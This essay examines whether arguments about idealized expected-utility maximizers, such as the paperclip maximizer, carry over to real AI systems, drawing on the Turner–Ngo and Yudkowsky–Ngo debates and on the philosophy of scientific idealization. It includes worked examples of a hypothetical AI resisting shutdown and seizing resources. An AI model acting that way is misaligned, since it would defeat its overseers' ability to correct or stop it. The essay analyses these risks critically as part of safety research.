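# The limiting-case defense of idealized maximizers in AI risk reasoning

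## Idealized maximizers and the conclusions drawn from them

An idealized maximizer is an imagined agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function. Nobody could build such an agent, but people rely heavily on it when they argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, meaning that AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. They typically start with a system far more capable than people, suppose that its goal differs from what people want, and ask which actions would best serve that goal. They usually conclude that the system would resist shutdown, gather resources and push humans out of the way, almost regardless of its goal.

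The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this reasoning in the 2000s. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) still cites both men for the claim that AI agents are likely to develop self-preservation and power-seeking no matter what goal they start with. People disagree about whether conclusions about an imagined perfect agent carry over to real machines.

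### Utility, expected utility and policies

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent prefers. Actions rarely lead to one outcome for certain, so decision theorists score an action by its expected utility: the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an action can lead to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

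EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 dollars with probability 0.3 and 200 dollars with probability 0.2. For someone whose utility is the number of dollars, the lottery is worth 50 + 90 + 40 = 180 dollars, so that person would turn down a guaranteed 175 dollars to play. Someone whose utility is the square root of the payout would take the 175. Neither is making a mistake by the standards of expected utility theory, which requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another but leaves open what the agent prefers.

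The utility numbers need not exist anywhere inside the agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options, ties allowed. Transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity and independence govern preferences over mixtures of lotteries. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is called coherent. Philosophers disagree about whether its utility function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, or only summarizes its choices. If the function is only a summary, a machine with no code about paperclips could count as a paperclip maximizer, provided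 that it chose as if it were maximizing paperclips.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by rewarding good results, express much the same idea in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, uses the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and the reward is −3 if the battery dies during a search, because somebody has to rescue the robot. "Search when high, recharge when low" is one policy and "always search" is another. Which one earns more reward depends on how often a search on a low battery ends in a rescue.

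From every starting situation, an optimal policy has an expected total reward at least as high as any other policy's. Later rewards often count for less in this total. Reward serves as utility here, so an agent that follows an optimal policy is an idealized maximizer of reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) rely on this connection in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, where they treat optimal policies as a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents" and prove theorems about power-seeking.

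### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example of a dangerous maximizer comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. He first uses the example to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Later, he describes a well-meaning team that creates such a machine through a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine starts turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

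Moving from this picture to a general worry about AI requires two further claims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called one of them the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can be applied to counting sand grains as well as to medicine. He allowed for some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't establish which goals future systems are likely to have. It does undercut the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would realize on its own that making paperclips isn't worthwhile.

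The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls the pursuit of these common means "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot, which *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) discusses in some detail. A robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, since an unplugged robot wins no games. It also has reasons to acquire computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors, and to resist an update that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the unplugging argument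 to a single conditional.

Bostrom lists five convergent means: survival, the preservation of one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He attached qualifications that retellings tend to omit. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for gathering resources or that faces rivals of similar power.

The thesis also relies on an inference that can fail. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that Bostrom's wording joins the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Money helps with most goals, including Thorstad's, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He notes that many arguments get from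 the first claim to the second by assuming that AI agents have goals and optimize them, often in something like the expected-utility sense. The inference does hold for an idealized maximizer, since a paperclip maximizer would rob the bank if that yielded more expected paperclips than any alternative.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its operators want to switch it off. If the agent accepts shutdown, it will have made 100 paperclips. If it resists, it has a 60% chance of making 10,000 and otherwise makes none.

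Accepting has an expected utility of 100. Resisting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,000, so the agent resists. It would do so at any chance of success above 1%. The agent resists because staying on produces more paperclips; the calculation gives no value to survival itself or to harming the operators. The arithmetic would be the same if the agent were maximizing postage stamps or decimals of pi, which makes this a simple example of instrumental convergence.

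The result depends on the shape of the utility function. An agent that valued having 100 paperclips, but no surplus, would score resistance at 60% of a full success and acceptance at 100%, so it would let the operators switch it off. Bostrom was wary of taking much comfort from modest goals, however. He observed that an expected-utility maximizer that wanted just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to test repeatedly whether it had really made 32 good ones, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Each test would add less expected utility than the one before, but a perfect maximizer doesn't disregard a gain because it is small.

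### What the idealization assumes

The shutdown calculation is short because the idealization removes whatever might complicate it. One simplification is that the agent has a single, fixed goal. An agent that also cared about doing what its operators ask would weigh that against the 5,900 extra paperclips it could expect from resisting, and might well accept shutdown.

The agent's preferences are also complete and consistent, meaning that it can compare any two options and its rankings never run in a circle. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could keep driving from city to city, wasting time and energy, without ever ending up better off by their own standards. No utility function represents those preferences, or those of an agent that has no view on whether a thousand paperclips are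 worth an act of disobedience.

The agent also has unlimited computation. The 60% and the 10,000 were given in the example, but a real agent would have to estimate such figures for every action open to it and for the long chains of consequences that follow from each. Finally, the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, in strange circumstances as reliably as in familiar ones, whether or not any designer ever thought of that action.

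### Pseudo-agents

No physical system meets these conditions, and the shortfall is clearest in computation. Backgammon has fully known rules and about 10²⁰ positions. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, estimated that the fastest computers of the time would need thousands of years to find optimal play by solving the equations that define it. They describe optimality as an ideal that learning agents can only approximate. TD-Gammon plays backgammon with exceptional skill, but it may choose badly in a large fraction of all positions because so many of them never come up in games against experts. Outside board games, an agent faces far more situations and isn't given the rules.

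People do not fit the description either. Decision theorists have long known that typical people violate expected utility theory, and Bostrom wrote in his 2003 paper that humans may have no identifiable top goal.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace concludes that any physical thing that pushes toward a goal must be something less than a utility maximizer, because maximizing utility is computationally intractable. She calls such things "pseudo-agents", and humans are pseudo-agents at best. A pseudo-agent may tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so.

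Systems can be pseudo-agents to different degrees. Grace's range starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and then one that intelligently controls the windows. After much more refinement, the thermostat becomes a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along this range, though they are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. She also doubts that the range has only one dimension, since how consistently a system evaluates its options could vary separately from how inclined it is to make itself more consistent.

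Some systems could be very useful while staying low on the range. Grace imagines a household robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever its body is in the hallway. She calls this a weak pseudo-agent. It would not look for new ways to keep the house tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. In the shutdown example, it would never compare 6,000 with 100, and it would do nothing about a person reaching for the switch unless one of its rules happened to cover that situation. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing systems closer to this kind than to a maximizer, but added that the systems of that time were not the concern.

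The complaint against the catastrophe arguments is that they are about an agent that always maximizes, whereas every real system is a pseudo-agent, so the arguments describe nothing real. According to the limiting-case defense, idealized maximizers are still informative about real AI because real systems approach them as optimization pressure grows, much as ever smoother surfaces approach a frictionless plane. Optimization pressure here is how hard training, design, competition and the systems' changes to themselves select for better results. Omohundro reasoned this way as early as 2008, when he said that a self-improving AI would have an incentive to remove its own irrationalities unless the drawbacks of doing so were too great, and that the limit of this process was a rational economic agent.

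## The defense, premise by premise

### Spherical cows and black holes

Around 2020, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Richard Ngo argued about the value of studying perfect agents, in the comments under Ngo's short posts on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in their field. Ngo told Turner, who had led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided.

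Ngo used humans as an example. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, so one could ask what arrangement of neurons would be best for that purpose. A person with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help anyone predict what actual people do.

Turner had two reasons for starting with the optimum. People often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, so it matters what an agent would do there. Theorems about optimal behavior are also easier to prove than the ones a realistic theory would need, about behavior within some margin ε of optimal. He admitted that the convergence proofs he had in mind cover only tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for every situation and which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that practically none of the agents anyone cares about come with such a proof.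 He also didn't think people had to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it, wasn't going to take over the world.

Turner compared himself to someone who explains how spherical cows roll downhill and is told that real cows aren't spheres. He thought it was better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences matter than to tell everyone to stop thinking about spheres. Ngo answered that some simplified models are useful but others leave people understanding less than before, and that Turner hadn't shown which kind his were. In Ngo's version of the analogy, describing the cow as a sphere requires making it infinitely heavy. The model seems to predict that the cow will roll downhill, but it actually predicts that the cow will swallow the nearby spacetime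 and the bottom of the hill will fall into its event horizon.

Ngo said that AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is brute-force search, which differs from intelligence but "happens to look the same in the infinite limit". He likewise described an optimal tabular policy as a cheat sheet rather than a skill. He compared both to Blockhead, which few people would study to learn how thinking works. Blockhead is the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to anything a person could say.

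This objection is more fundamental than the complaint that no perfect agent exists. A rough plane and a frictionless one differ only in friction, but if Ngo is right, a real agent and AIXI get their results in different ways. Learning about one may then reveal little about the other, even if their scores become similar.

In response, Turner narrowed his claim. If the laws of physics gave godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, nearly every optimal agent would perform it immediately, but it would be silly to expect a real agent to discover it. He thought shutdown was different. His theorems imply that, for most goals, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown. People can see this without being optimal themselves, so a superintelligent agent could presumably see it too.

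Ngo's last objection was that an agent learns its goals during training, and those goals may not resemble the reward function used to train it. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan toward outcomes. If so, training on almost any reward would produce agents that do well without seeking survival or resources. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but he still doubted that the idealized theory was making anyone reason worse.

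He later changed his mind. In a note added to the thread, he wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that not listening had been a serious error that made his own work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan internally and score their plans with a utility function over the concepts they use for planning. On his website, he calls the optimal-policy setting a misleading way to think about alignment. He prefers a later paper of his that traces the power-seeking results to retargetability, which is roughly how easily a change of goal redirects an agent's behavior. He thinks this version has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

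Turner's retraction is good evidence against using optimal policies as a model of trained systems, since he had strong reasons to defend that approach. But it doesn't show whether training will produce agents that plan internally.

### Carnot engines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects it will. He and Ngo debated this in a series of online chats in September 2021, which MIRI later published. Yudkowsky compared expected utility theory to thermodynamics.

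A heat engine turns some of the heat flowing from a hot place to a cold one into useful work. The Carnot engine is an imaginary heat engine with no friction and no wasted heat flow. It turns the largest possible fraction of the heat into work, which is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is one half. Nobody has ever built a Carnot engine, but every steam turbine is subject to its limit. Yudkowsky imagined an inventor who asks why his engine should obey thermodynamics, given that he isn't building one of those Carnot engines from the textbook. He thought people make the same mistake when they dismiss expected utility because real minds don't calculate it.

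Yudkowsky argued that humans get things done only insofar as their parts work together in a way that resembles the ideal. Someone who buys an item for five apples on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples has lost an apple for nothing. Training that removes such losses makes a system more consistent, even if nothing inside it represents a utility function. He called the result an imperfect shadow of a higher structure. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and moderated the chats, argued that a plan that still works when circumstances change must have steps that don't undo one another, whatever produced it.

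Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. He accepted that it fits a lot of what people already knew about human behavior, but pointed out that it's easy to overrate a theory that elegantly fits existing data. If the theory were as fundamental as Yudkowsky believed, Ngo argued, it should have led to insights in unexpected areas. Yudkowsky said that it makes plenty of ordinary predictions. For instance, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for another. He also predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood, and use both to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo repeated that he was asking for predictions that had already come true. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from,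 natural selection and humans, and that people who decline to use a theory about them rely on unstated theories instead.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that his argument was as certain as physics. He said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would just tell people that they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. In a follow-up discussion, he compared expected utility to calculus, which nobody tests by asking for its past predictions. He wrote that people should instead ask how anyone knows that a particular real thing ends up close to the abstraction. Ngo thought they first needed to ask whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was defined clearly enough for anyone to predict anything with it.

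John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, tried to supply the missing prediction. Bacteria can often turn substance A into B and also B into A, depending on which is scarce. Wentworth predicted that a bacterium won't waste energy by running both reactions in a circle. More generally, we should be able to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. If biologists found an exception, he would expect it to serve some function they had overlooked. If it served none, he would count that as strong evidence against the theory. The prediction could be tested, though Wentworth hadn't seen any results. Even if it held everywhere, it would show only that selection removes waste, and an organism can avoid waste without scheming against anyone.

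Two LessWrong readers commented on the Carnot comparison. One said that if an engine appeared to beat the Carnot limit, he would conclude that it was drawing on an unseen source of energy, not that thermodynamics was wrong. The other pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. An electric motor can turn far more than half of its input energy into work without violating thermodynamics. So one has to know that a machine is the right kind before applying the theory to it, and Ngo doubted that AI is.

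Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined the later chats, had elsewhere doubted that there is any ideal reasoner that plays the role of a Carnot engine. Even if there is, he thought it unlikely that people would find it, understand it and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrived by other means. Like Yudkowsky, he expected that, other things equal, more advanced agents would act more like ideal ones, if ideal ones exist. He also expected them to be harder to exploit through money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but leave the agent worse off by its own standards. But he didn't think it followed that such agents would have simple utility functions or work by calculating expected utilities.

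### The four premises

The limiting-case defense needs more than a theory of ideal agents, since it is meant to show how real systems will behave. It has four premises:

1. Pressure: optimization pressure makes systems more coherent.
2. Endpoint: the system at the end of this process is an expected utility maximizer with the dangerous properties, such as resisting shutdown and gathering resources.
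3. Nearness: systems near the endpoint behave much as it does.
4. Arrival: the systems that matter will be near enough.

Together, the premises imply that the systems that matter will behave dangerously in roughly the ways the idealized maximizer does. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although AI might still be dangerous for other reasons, such as people using it to harm one another.

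If the pressure premise is false, developers could keep making systems better at their tasks without making them more like a maximizer, and the maximizer wouldn't be the limit of that process. Grace's tidying robot, for example, could improve if developers just gave it more if-then rules. Yudkowsky doubted that this would get very far, because the world is so complicated that matching a planner would take an unmanageable number of rules, whereas a planner can work out what to do in cases that nobody wrote down. Ngo thought that training could still leave gaps. He imagined an AI trained to carry out experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at science over that period but forget what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, because it had never needed to remember for that long. Such an AI would be coherent in some respects and not in others, and more training of the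 same kind wouldn't necessarily change that.

The endpoint premise combines two claims, that the endpoint is an expected utility maximizer and that it is dangerous. The first would be false if, for example, systems could keep becoming more competent while leaving some options unranked. The second doesn't follow from the first. Turner acknowledged in his exchange with Ngo that if a utility function can assign any number to any complete history of the universe, any behavior maximizes some utility function. The tidying robot maximizes a function that gives 1 to every history in which it follows its rules and 0 to every other. An argument from coherence to resisting shutdown has to assume a certain kind of goal, such as one for which more time and resources keep bringing more reward. Turner thought that most reward functions people would write down are of this kind, because they add up rewards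 over time and the same methods of earning them keep working.

Ngo suggested that an AI could just as well have something like obedience as its rough goal. Yudkowsky thought obedience would be much harder to train than paperclip-making, and Soares explained why by comparing a plan to a laser. People want the plan to stay on target when it meets fog or mirrors, but to be deflected when the obstacle is a human trying to switch the AI off or change its goal. That combination is unusual, so training is unlikely to produce it unless developers know how to aim for it. This is an argument about difficulty, and Yudkowsky said that someone with enough knowledge could build such a mind. If the endpoint premise is false, pressure may well produce extremely coherent AI that lets people turn it off.

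The nearness premise can fail even for a system that scores close to the maximum. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips an hour for 1,000 hours, or 10,000 in total, and its operators want to switch it off an hour early, when it will have made 9,990. A perfect maximizer that could stop them without losing any output would do so to make the last 10. A machine that always scores within 0.1% of the maximum could still let them switch it off. But if they tried to switch it off after only 10 hours, it would have made just 100 paperclips, and it would have to resist to stay within 0.1%. Whether near-maximizers behave like maximizers therefore depends on how much the dangerous behavior increases their score. If the nearness premise is false for that behavior, facts about the perfect maximizer don't carry over to real systems, however capable they are.

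This also creates a tension with the arrival premise. A stricter standard of "near" makes it more plausible that near systems behave like the endpoint, but less plausible that any system will meet the standard. A defender has to use the same standard for both claims.

As for arrival, the systems that matter are the ones that could take over, or that people would rely on to stop others from building one that could. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo bases his doubt mainly on the history of AI, in which systems far less general than people had expected met several grand challenges. An algorithm that is practically useless for real-world tasks mastered chess, which people once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning. He thought that AI might similarly surpass humans at alignment research while remaining fairly bad at pursuing large-scale goals over long periods. If so, people could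 get help from it before anyone built something close to a maximizer.

Yudkowsky accepted that AI could outperform people at many tasks without being able to take over the world. But he thought that any task big enough to protect the world from other AI would require the dangerous kind of planning. His example was inventing a new field of engineering where detailed simulations either don't exist or take too much computing power. He also believed that the oddities that keep humans from acting like ideal agents already start to fade in people like Einstein or von Neumann, who after all knew about utility functions. One LessWrong commenter objected that von Neumann ate gluttonously, reportedly wrecked a car about once a year, and was terrified of dying at the end of his life, which doesn't look like trading off risks with a utility function. Both von Neumann's behavior and his interest in utility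 functions are weak evidence about AI.

If the arrival premise is false, the idealized maximizer may accurately describe some far-future system and still be a bad guide to the systems that determine how things turn out. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky is about this. Ngo agreed that a large amount of what Yudkowsky called consequentialism, choosing whatever leads to a particular outcome, would be very dangerous, but he questioned how much of it the first powerful systems would have.

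### Weaker uses of the ideal

People who reject the full defense can still have good reasons to think about perfect agents. The least controversial is that a perfect agent sets a bound on performance, as the Carnot engine does for heat engines. This reason requires only that the optimum is well defined, and doesn't depend on any of the four premises.

But a bound may be far from anything achievable. Yudkowsky sometimes asked people to picture a time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. It could buy the winning ticket in a perfectly random lottery, which a superintelligence couldn't do unless it found some way to rig the draw. So a bound can rule out feats beyond even a perfect agent, but it can't show that a real system will manage the feats a perfect agent could.

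The ideal also helps predict what a capable agent will not do. Turner didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he confidently predicted that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. He used the same reasoning against the idea that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would keep humans around to trade with them. If people can already see that it would get more paperclips by killing them and taking their resources, it won't trade, even if nobody can say what its best plan is. Yudkowsky similarly said that such an agent wouldn't miss a strategy that we can see.

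This argument works without the nearness premise or the claim that all systems are heading for the same endpoint. It requires only a small part of the arrival premise, that the agent is good enough at pursuing its goal to notice and take an option people have already noticed. It also requires that the agent have the goal in question, which is where Turner's inference about shutdown is weakest. Kasparov certainly wanted to win at chess. But Ngo pointed out that people often know a trained network's reward function without knowing what the network learned to pursue. They therefore can't be sure which options count as blunders.

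A perfect agent can also be a first step in research. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), for example, presents BoMAI, an agent based on AIXI and designed so that, with enough experience, it has no ambition to gain power in the outside world. BoMAI needs too much computation to run. The paper defends studying it on the grounds that nobody can formally evaluate "future AI", so the alternative to analyzing some well-defined algorithm is hand-waving. The hope is that developers can later copy the safety features into practical systems, after checking that they still work.

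For this purpose, the researcher needs only a narrow version of the nearness premise, that the particular feature survives when someone replaces the ideal agent with one that can run. It doesn't matter whether optimization pressure will turn real systems into AIXI. Ngo aimed his black hole joke at this use, because a feature might work only with unlimited computation. Turner's experience offers evidence both for and against this use. He came to regard the optimal-policy setting as misleading, but studying it eventually led him to retargetability, which he considers more realistic.

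Finally, Turner used the optimum to assign a burden of proof. If a design would be unsafe at the optimum but its developers expect it to be safe in practice, he thought they should have a strong story for why. This argument depends on the second half of the endpoint premise, that the optimum is dangerous, at least for the design in question. It also depends on training pushing the system toward that optimum to some degree. It doesn't require that the system will get close, or that it would behave like the optimum if it did. The developers would have to make their case on those two points.

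Ngo was suspicious of arguments that put the whole burden of proof on doubters. In the discussion that followed the 2021 chats, he noted that people have also proposed deep theories linking advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution, and that nobody should have to refute each of these before ignoring it. That is a fair objection to treating expected utility theory as correct until someone disproves it, but Turner was asking for less. His demand applies to developers whose own design is unsafe at the optimum, and they could meet it by showing, for example, that training stops well before the system finds the dangerous strategies.

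## When reasoning from a limit works in science

Ngo told Turner that some simplified models help people and others mislead them, and that Turner hadn't shown which kind his was. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for decades. They call a falsehood deliberately built into a model an idealization, and the perfectly rational agent is one of their stock examples. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues list it alongside point masses and isolated populations in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*. Many of the cases philosophers have worked out in detail come from physics, where people can compare the idealized answer with a measurement.

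### Reasons for leaving things out

Galileo imagined a pendulum swinging without air on a weightless wire that doesn't stretch. It would swing forever, and the time per swing would grow with the square root of the wire's length, so a wire four times as long would double the time. The swings of the pendulums he built died down and didn't all take the same time. But Galileo knew what he had left out, and he had a theory of how air slows a moving body.

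*Galilean Idealization*, by the philosopher Ernan McMullin (1985), defends the method of leaving out complications to make a problem manageable, then putting them back one at a time. If the predictions get closer to the measurements as the complications return, the simple model probably had something right. One of McMullin's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which holds the nucleus still and ignores relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld put relativity back and accounted for small splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines that Bohr's model had missed. Sommerfeld's model reduces to Bohr's when the electron is slow. Physicists already knew from relativity what to add, so Sommerfeld didn't have to invent a correction to fit the lines.

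Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, distinguishes Galilean idealization from two other kinds. In minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the main causes of a phenomenon and don't plan to add the rest, because more detail wouldn't explain it any better. In multiple-models idealization, researchers keep several models that contradict one another, as weather forecasters do, because no single model serves all their purposes. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each kind needs its own justification. If so, the fact that physicists idealize doesn't by itself justify the use of idealized maximizers.

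If the limiting-case defense is Galilean, someone should be able to put limited computation and mixed goals back into the model and see whether the conclusion about shutdown changes. If it is minimalist, the defender needs a reason to believe that those features don't affect the conclusion. A defense that used multiple models would call for robustness analysis, which checks whether a result holds across models with different simplifying assumptions.

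### From the limit system to the real one

Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, work out when someone can learn about a real slope by studying a frictionless one. They begin with a parameter that separates the real system from the ideal one, such as the amount of friction, and a property of interest, such as how far a block has slid. They then consider a series of systems in which the parameter gets closer and closer to its ideal value. The inference needs three conditions:

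1. Along the series, the property gets arbitrarily close to some value, the limit value.
2. The limit system, in which the parameter has exactly its ideal value, has a definite value of the property.
3. These two values are equal.

If all three conditions hold, the limit is regular. For any margin of error ε, there is some distance δ such that every system whose parameter is within δ of the ideal has a value of the property within ε of the limit system's. Someone who knows the limit system's value can therefore give a range for a real system that close to the ideal. If the value that the property approaches differs from its value in the limit system, the limit is singular, and a real system's parameter can be extremely close to the ideal while its property remains far from the limit system's.

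The third condition matters because the limit value is what the members of the series approach, and the limit system isn't one of them.

For the slope, suppose that a block starts from rest on a surface tilted at an angle θ. Gravity accelerates it along the slope by g sin θ, where g is about 9.8 meters per second squared. Friction reduces this by μg cos θ, where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how strongly the surfaces grip each other. After t seconds the block has covered

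x = ½gt²(sin θ − μ cos θ).

On a 30-degree slope, a frictionless block slides 9.8 meters in 2 seconds. With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.05, roughly right for a waxed ski on snow, it slides about 8.95 meters. As μ shrinks to zero, the distance approaches 9.8 meters, which is also the distance at μ = 0, so the limit is regular.

The frictionless model overstates the distance by ½gt²μ cos θ. To keep this error below ε, we need

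μ < 2ε/(gt² cos θ).

(The formula that Nguyen and Frigg print leaves out g.) Predicting the block's position to within 1 meter after 2 seconds requires a μ below about 0.059. The waxed block meets that requirement, but its μ is too high for a prediction to within 10 centimeters, which requires a μ below about 0.006. The requirement also gets stricter over time. After 10 seconds, the waxed block is 21 meters behind the frictionless one.

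These formulas assume that the block moves. If μ is greater than tan θ, which is about 0.58 at 30 degrees, friction keeps a block at rest from sliding, but the frictionless model still gives 9.8 meters. Nguyen and Frigg point out that one can apply the same reasoning at any level of friction by widening the margin of error. At μ = 0.6 the margin is about 10.2 meters, which supports only the true but useless conclusion that the block is somewhere between 0.4 meters up the slope and 20 meters down it.

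Less precise conclusions can hold much further from the limit. At μ = 0.3 the block covers only 4.7 meters, less than half the frictionless distance, but it still slides downhill. Someone who only wanted to know whether to stand below it could rely on the frictionless model for any μ up to 0.58. Most conclusions about idealized maximizers, such as that a system will resist shutdown, are similarly rough, so they might hold for systems far from ideal. But a rough conclusion can become completely wrong past some threshold, and a defender would need to know where that threshold is.

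The slope example is unusually easy because its equation includes everything that matters. Real slopes are bumpy, real skiers aren't rectangular blocks, and unknown forces may be acting on them. Nguyen and Frigg accept that in practice nobody can prove that the limit is regular, because the proof would require an exact equation for the real skier. Scientists assume that it is regular and estimate the error from what they know about forces. Some confidence is justified in mechanics, where this kind of reasoning has worked for problems ranging from planetary orbits to rocket launches. Inferences from perfect agents to AI have no comparable record, which was roughly Ngo's complaint when he asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions.

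Even in mechanics, the assumption that small errors have small effects sometimes fails. Henri Poincaré showed that when three bodies attract one another, paths that start almost identically can end up far apart. Before then, physicists had taken for granted that a small error in a planet's starting position would cause only a small error in its later path. In systems like Poincaré's, they can rely on this only for a limited time.

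Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, argues that even Galileo's pendulum is a doubtful case. Part of the air resistance on it grows with the square of its speed, and physicists can't solve the resulting equation exactly. They can calculate a very accurate correction, but Wayne objects that they do so by assuming the motion is periodic, which they know from watching pendulums and not from the equation. He also notes that any air resistance, however slight, makes the long-run behavior different in kind, because the real pendulum's swings shrink toward nothing and the ideal one's never do. The limit is singular for that long-run behavior, but it is regular over the first ten swings, where thinner air brings the real pendulum as close to the ideal one as anyone likes.

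### Staircases, capsules and cigars

Nguyen and Frigg illustrate a singular limit with someone buying carpet for a staircase 1 unit high and 1 unit deep. It has so many steps that it looks like a straight ramp, so the buyer measures it as a ramp and gets √2, or about 1.41 units. But the vertical parts of the steps always add up to 1 unit and the horizontal parts to another, so the stairs need 2 units of carpet and the buyer gets almost 30% too little. Doubling the number of steps makes each one smaller but leaves the total at 2. The limit value of the carpet length is therefore 2, while the limit system, the ramp, is only about 1.41 units long.

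The ramp would be a good model for someone painting the wall under the same stairs. With n steps, the area between the stairs and the ramp is 1/(2n), which shrinks toward zero as steps are added. At 16 steps it is about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the wall under the ramp. So the same series of staircases has a regular limit for area and a singular one for length. An AI system's score and the actions it takes to earn that score are also separate properties. Even if training brings the score arbitrarily close to the maximum, the actions may not approach those of a perfect maximizer.

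Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealizations, which people often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied, such as the statement that a stone falling through thin air has a speed of about gt after t seconds. An idealization, in Norton's sense, is another system, real or imaginary, with properties that inexactly describe the one being studied, such as a stone falling through a vacuum with a speed of exactly gt. We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by discarding the imaginary system, but we can't always do the reverse, as Norton shows using the ratio of surface area to volume for three growing shapes.

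One shape is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with a rounded cap at each end. If the cylinder has length a, the ratio is

(2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3).

Consider a capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 with a hemisphere on each end. Its ratio of surface area to volume is about 2.12 when the cylinder's length is 10 and 2.01 when it is 100, and the ratio approaches 2 as the length grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

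The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so it approaches 0 as the sphere grows. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, because a sphere consists of all the points at a fixed distance from a center, and no point is infinitely far from the center. We can use the limit to conclude that huge spheres have very little surface area for their volume, but not to draw conclusions about an infinite sphere.

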